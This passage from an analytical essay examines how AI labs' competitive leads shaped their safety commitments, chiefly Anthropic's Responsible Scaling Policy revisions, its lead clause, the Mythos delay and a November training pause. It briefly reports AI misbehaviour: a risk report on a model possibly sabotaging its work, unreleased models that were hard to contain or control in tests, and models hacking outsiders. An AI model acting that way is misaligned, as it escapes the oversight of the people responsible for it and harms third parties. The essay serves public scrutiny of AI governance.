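| Timing | Narrowed while ahead, as Sutskever had foreseen in 2016 | Mostly changed once rivals had caught up | Dropped after Google had fallen behind | Narrowed while behind |
| Direction | Looser | Looser, except for the conditions that two states imposed | Looser | Looser |
| Comparison with other companies | Google also began to publish less | Anthropic had a similar clause about rivals first | OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had already accepted defence work | OpenAI became slightly more open the same summer |
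| Reversal when the lead shrank | Partial, in 2025 | None | None | Does not apply |

OpenAI became more secretive mainly while it was ahead, and weakened its promises of restraint mainly after others had caught up. Both changes could have happened without any change in the company's values. A leader has more to lose by being open because its secrets are worth more, and restraint is riskier when a rival can use the delay to get ahead. The military rule doesn't fit this pattern, because OpenAI relaxed it before its rivals had clearly caught up.

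OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is also a partial exception. The company paused some training and testing of its strongest models after the Hugging Face attack, and later said this decision had set it back competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A simple version of the rivalry view would not predict that OpenAI would accept such a setback while Anthropic was at least level with it. But the setback was limited, since OpenAI restarted its largest training run ten days after announcing on 18 August that it would slow its training while it improved its safeguards.

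## Anthropic's promises about what it would do with a lead

OpenAI's Charter covers what the company should do if somebody else comes close to artificial general intelligence first. In February 2026, Anthropic added a promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy for the opposite situation, in which Anthropic is far ahead. The same revision dropped a much broader promise.

### From a duty to pause to a set of recommendations

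The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied safeguards to what a model could do and arranged them in numbered steps called AI Safety Levels. If a model was about to reach the next level before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause the model's development and release. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

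Anthropic broadened the exceptions to the duty before dropping it. Version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Thirteen months later, version 2.0 expanded this exception into the escape clause about rivals with weaker safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that every commitment in the policy was then conditional in principle.

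| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic will pause if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exception for rivals' conduct, and tests every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes, and two separate thresholds for AI research |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
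| 3.0 | February 2026 | No unilateral duty to pause, but new risk reports, safety goals and promises about competitors |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research, and a reminder that Anthropic may pause in other cases |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power over outside reviews for the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
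| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised threshold for AI research, and fewer guaranteed readers of the full risk reports |

Anthropic twice narrowed a requirement shortly before having to meet it. On 14 May 2025, when it was about to apply its third safety level for the first time, it amended a footnote so that the level's security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Until then, the policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor and published a marked-up copy. It activated the standard later that month.

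The second case came in early 2026. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in writing how it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. On 10 February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but conceded that this was getting harder to rule out and that doing so relied on more subjective assessments than the company would like. It voluntarily published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and the duty attached to it, and kept only a much higher threshold.

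Anthropic attributed the February rewrite mainly to the collective action problem, and Karnofsky to flaws in the old policy's design. Both reasons may be sincere, and companies often discover that a rule is unworkable only when it is about to apply. But neither change required an exclusive capability. In May 2025 Google's models were at least level with Anthropic's, so an approaching obligation explains the change made that month better than a lead does.

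### The lead clause, phrase by phrase

Anthropic's promise about what it would do with a lead is in an appendix on competitors. It uses the earlier definition of a lead, which requires a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adds some detail on what "highly capable" means. A model that can do the work of all the company's researchers and engineers qualifies even if it costs up to about five times as much as they do. A doubling of the pace of AI progress through automation would also count, and the policy includes an example of one. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year:

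normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold progress
doubled pace: 9 × 9 = 81-fold progress in one year

Version 3.0 could be read as requiring only that AI double researchers' productivity. Doubling what goes into research does not necessarily double what comes out, so the reading Anthropic chose in April is more demanding. Anthropic described the change as a clarification, and it may well have been one, but the promise now takes effect later than some readers of the February text would have expected.

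The policy doesn't explain what would count as clear evidence or how long "soon" is. The evidence would have to cover all competitors' models, including unreleased ones and those of Chinese companies. Anthropic could get some of it from disclosures like OpenAI's in autumn 2026, when it published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Shaya Zarkesh, who left Anthropic in 2026 after leading one of its research infrastructure teams, describes such figures in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) as among the most closely guarded information at AI companies, but only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do.

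If the clause applies, Anthropic must delay both development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Under its recommendations for the industry, that argument should show that even a team backed by a leading state would not become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe by using the company's products or stealing the model. It should also show that nobody inside the company, including the chief executive, could misuse the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one on its own. Karnofsky thought that meeting a requirement like protection against theft by states might take a pause of several years.

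The delay would probably end much sooner, because it lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic needs clear evidence for the duty to begin, but only has to stop believing in its lead for the duty to end. Waiting also uses up the lead. If Anthropic stands still while its rivals continue at their usual pace,

longest required delay ≈ lead at the start − smallest lead that still counts as significant

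If Anthropic had a six-month lead and the smallest significant lead were two months, the delay could last at most four months. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the LessWrong user CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead when it wants to slow down. With a lead that short, the clause would require almost no delay.

Anthropic also promised that if all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it would match their level of safety and delay its own work if necessary. Neither promise covers a close competitor with weak safeguards, the situation Anthropic said it was preparing for when it dropped the unilateral pause. The company has therefore promised to wait in the cases where waiting is least likely to lose it the lead.

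The clause is still in version 3.4, but Anthropic does not appear to have declared that it applies. In February Anthropic said that its models did not yet require outside review, a requirement that depends partly on the same "highly capable" threshold. AI led 26 percent of Anthropic's research in August, which is well short of replacing every researcher. Outsiders would find it harder to judge whether automation had doubled the pace of progress.

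### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can stop

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose revisions to it. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Because the Trust is only consulted, it cannot veto a revision. Anthropic set it up to choose a majority of the directors, so the trustees could gradually replace a board that kept loosening the policy, but this would be a slow way to stop a particular change.

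The Trust has more direct power over risk reports. If Anthropic wants to proceed with a risky model largely because other companies' models already pose similar dangers, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. Since 29 April the Trust has also been able to request an outside review, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers needs the Trust's approval.

The policy does not require a vote on whether Anthropic is in the lead. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so the company's managers could decide that a rival was close without asking the Trust. They would need the Trust's approval only if they then relied heavily on the rival's risks to justify Anthropic's own. Anthropic can also revise the policy without the agreement of any outside authority, although California requires it to publish a justification for any material change to its framework.

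### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

In the same week that it dropped the duty to pause, Anthropic kept another promise under pressure. It barred the military from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Department of War wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused to lift these limits, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department moved to label the company a supply chain risk.

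Amodei includes this dispute among the decisions that cost Anthropic the most commercially. OpenAI got the contract, though it lost some users to Anthropic as a result. The refusal and the government's response were public, but outsiders can learn much less about how the military uses the models it has, so they cannot easily check whether a company's limits are followed in practice.

The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to lose money over a stated value, but weaker evidence about the effect of an exclusive capability, because the government could turn to OpenAI within days. If no other company had offered a comparable model, officials would have had more reason to force Anthropic to give way, and Anthropic would have had more bargaining power.

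### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic came closest to having an exclusive capability with Mythos, a class of models that were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had the first Mythos model in February 2026 but did not make the models generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In the meantime, Anthropic shared them with a few partners for defensive security work. By October, according to Anthropic, a Chinese model called GLM-5.3 could nearly match Mythos at exploiting flaws.

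Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The company gave up four months of general sales, and rivals had that time to catch up. The partners got early access to a powerful tool, and people who relied on the software they protected presumably benefited too. Outsiders could see when Anthropic released Mythos and what safeguards it had, but they have only the company's word for how far ahead it was and cannot rule out more ordinary reasons for the delay, such as a shortage of computing power.

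Anthropic held Mythos back because of its hacking ability, even though its safety framework did not list hacking among the main dangers. Version 2.2 had listed cyber operations as an ability that Anthropic was still assessing. Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 removed those references without explanation, though they suggest that Anthropic may have decided such attacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic therefore loosened its policy by no longer mentioning cyber operations in the same month that it acquired a model it considered too dangerous to release because of its hacking ability.

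### Unreleased models and the November delay

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. The stronger models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed the companies could release their strongest models safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

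Anthropic responded that a model is not safe just because it stays inside the company, and that it might slow down or hold back. This concession is important because a developer that withholds a model from customers loses sales but can still use the model for research. Stix and colleagues had warned that a company could extend its lead this way without outsiders noticing. The Axios story relied on insiders' accounts, so outsiders can't check how capable or dangerous the models are. But if both companies have them, neither has an exclusive capability, even though the public has nothing comparable.

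Six days later, Amodei described three separate delays, which some news reports mixed up. First, Anthropic would delay pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that pretraining of the company's next model would begin at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. Second, the company had recently paused general releases of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not good enough, as Amodei wrote in a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Third, it had limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

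Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to the passage posted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). For a company three months ahead, it would be half the lead. Investors did not seem worried. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, though the rise may have had more to do with rumours, spread over the weekend, that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption.

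Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and it was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had more than 5,000 employees, so the 100 were about 2 percent of its staff, though probably a much larger share of the people who train models. Amodei also wanted the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait on its own.

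This fits the view that rivalry limits what a company will promise, since Anthropic volunteered for a short wait and left the long one to legislation. Anthropic also accepted a delay that its policy didn't clearly require, while its competitors were close. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz reports that one of Amodei's reasons is that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. The national lead may therefore have made the delay easier, even though the company's own lead was small.

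Competitors gain time from the delay, and the public gains if the next model turns out safer. Outsiders cannot yet tell how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have employee-like access at Anthropic and might be able to settle the question, if their access covers the training schedule and they can publish what they learn.

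### The joint statement on cryptography

On 5 December the two companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before publishing the statement. They did not name the algorithms or explain their methods, and they said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

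Both companies moved their own switch to newer encryption standards forward to the first half of 2027, which will require some engineering work. They also gave up any advantage from keeping the discovery entirely to themselves. The warning helps organizations that need to replace old encryption. The US government also benefits because it has details that other governments may lack, and one of its agencies reads foreign communications.

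The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that British officials, briefed by the United States, considered the discovery new and valid. Their assessment is better than the companies' word alone, but the public still cannot check how serious the weaknesses are or who is using them. The secrecy has a good justification, since publishing the methods would help attackers.

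The discovery was never exclusive to Anthropic, because OpenAI made one too. A company that expects its rival to find the same weakness gains little by staying silent and risks looking irresponsible later. The statement therefore doesn't show what either company would have done alone. The NSA faced that harder choice with weaknesses it thought nobody else could exploit, and it kept them secret.

### The critics and Amodei's replies

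In October Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, listed nine reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. Mowshowitz (2026) went through them in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Four were about Anthropic's effort to stay ahead: its own chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the growing share of that research led by its models. Two were objections to written commitments: version 3.0 and a separate compliance framework for regulators. He said the framework contained no binding rules on internal use.

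The other three were about what Anthropic told lawmakers and the public:

- A letter to Congress blamed incidents in which its models hacked outsiders on a misconfiguration, and Anthropic later retreated from it.
- The company commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House reached an accord with AI developers.
- A leaked draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state AI law.

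Amodei replied that the first four were ordinary business and came before his call to slow down, and he defended the two policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three better and took responsibility for them. He then listed nine decisions that he said had cost the company money and made AI safer. They included Anthropic's support for California's safety law, its strict filters against biological weapons, its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, its gift of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, the Mythos delay and the Pentagon dispute.

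Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive and doesn't think Amodei had a hidden motive for any of them. But he believes that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did, in ways the public could not see. He thinks Anthropic has a relatively strong safety culture that is still inadequate for the danger. Calvin and Amodei can both be right about most of their examples, since a company can make sacrifices while freeing itself from obligations to make them.

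Anthropic also changed its position on state laws after the criticism. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. The company was about to go public when Calvin complained, so it had commercial as well as moral reasons to listen. A company at or near the front was still subject to outside pressure.

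Nate Soares, who has long warned that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, makes a broader moral objection in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He notes that leaders of AI companies admit there is a sizable chance of such a disaster, but justify building the technology by saying that they cannot stop the race and can run it more safely than others. Soares is unsure whether building it on those grounds is morally acceptable. He is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to "change the circumstances", and he thinks Anthropic has not. He complains that Amodei changed the subject when a television interviewer asked him whether AI could kill everyone.

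Amodei's essay, published eleven days later, answers part of this. Amodei proposed legal limits on the pace of AI development, which would change the circumstances if Congress adopted them. He still considered a complete halt impossible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, though he didn't specify how it would decide that. Soares could reasonably reply that people whose company depends on continuing are poor judges of when to stop.

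Zarkesh describes how that judgement could go wrong without any bad intentions. People who believe Anthropic is the most careful developer have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, so each compromise that protects its position can seem right. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making AI more capable. It later aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding up its advance, and eventually came to see faster progress towards self-improving AI as desirable.

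This reasoning also gives Anthropic a motive to distrust its rivals, because it would be harder to justify racing against companies it considered responsible. That motive could affect the lead clause, since a company inclined to see its competitors as reckless and close behind will rarely find clear evidence that it is safely ahead. Zarkesh gives Anthropic much credit for the recent delay and the outside evaluators, but thinks the company has probably sped up the race overall. One former employee cannot show how typical these beliefs are, although most current employees would find it harder to criticize the company openly.

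### Scoring the case

| Test | Written promises | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The duty to pause went in the month that Anthropic first had Mythos, after about a year of internal argument | Anthropic held back Mythos while it was ahead, and delayed training when rivals were close |
| Direction | Looser on pausing, tighter on reporting | Often stricter than the policy required |
| Comparison with other companies | OpenAI also made its safeguards depend on rivals and has talked less about stepping aside | OpenAI took the Pentagon deal but also slowed its training in August |
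| Reversal when the lead shrank | The duty to pause has not returned | Anthropic showed more restraint in November, not less |

The timing of version 3.0 fits poorly with the view that a lead protects promises. Anthropic cited rivals when it gave up the duty to pause, yet by Amodei's account it had just built a model that put it several months ahead. But the timing is only weak evidence for the advantage view, because Karnofsky had argued for the change since early 2025, and a lead of a few months gave Anthropic little assurance that it could pause for years.

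Anthropic's conduct with Mythos fits the protective view much better, because the company was far enough ahead to give up some of its lead and did so. The November delay fits less well, because Anthropic slowed down when it had less room to do so. Public criticism, the company's new shareholders and alarming results from its own models could also explain that delay, and the available evidence doesn't show which of them does.

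For much of 2026, Anthropic held back models more often while giving up the rule that would have required it to, which left more of its caution to its managers' judgement. The lead clause would restore an obligation if Anthropic built a "highly capable" model well before anyone else. Its risk reports must discuss whether a model has crossed the "highly capable" threshold, but they don't have to estimate how close competitors are unless Anthropic uses its rivals' risks to justify its own.
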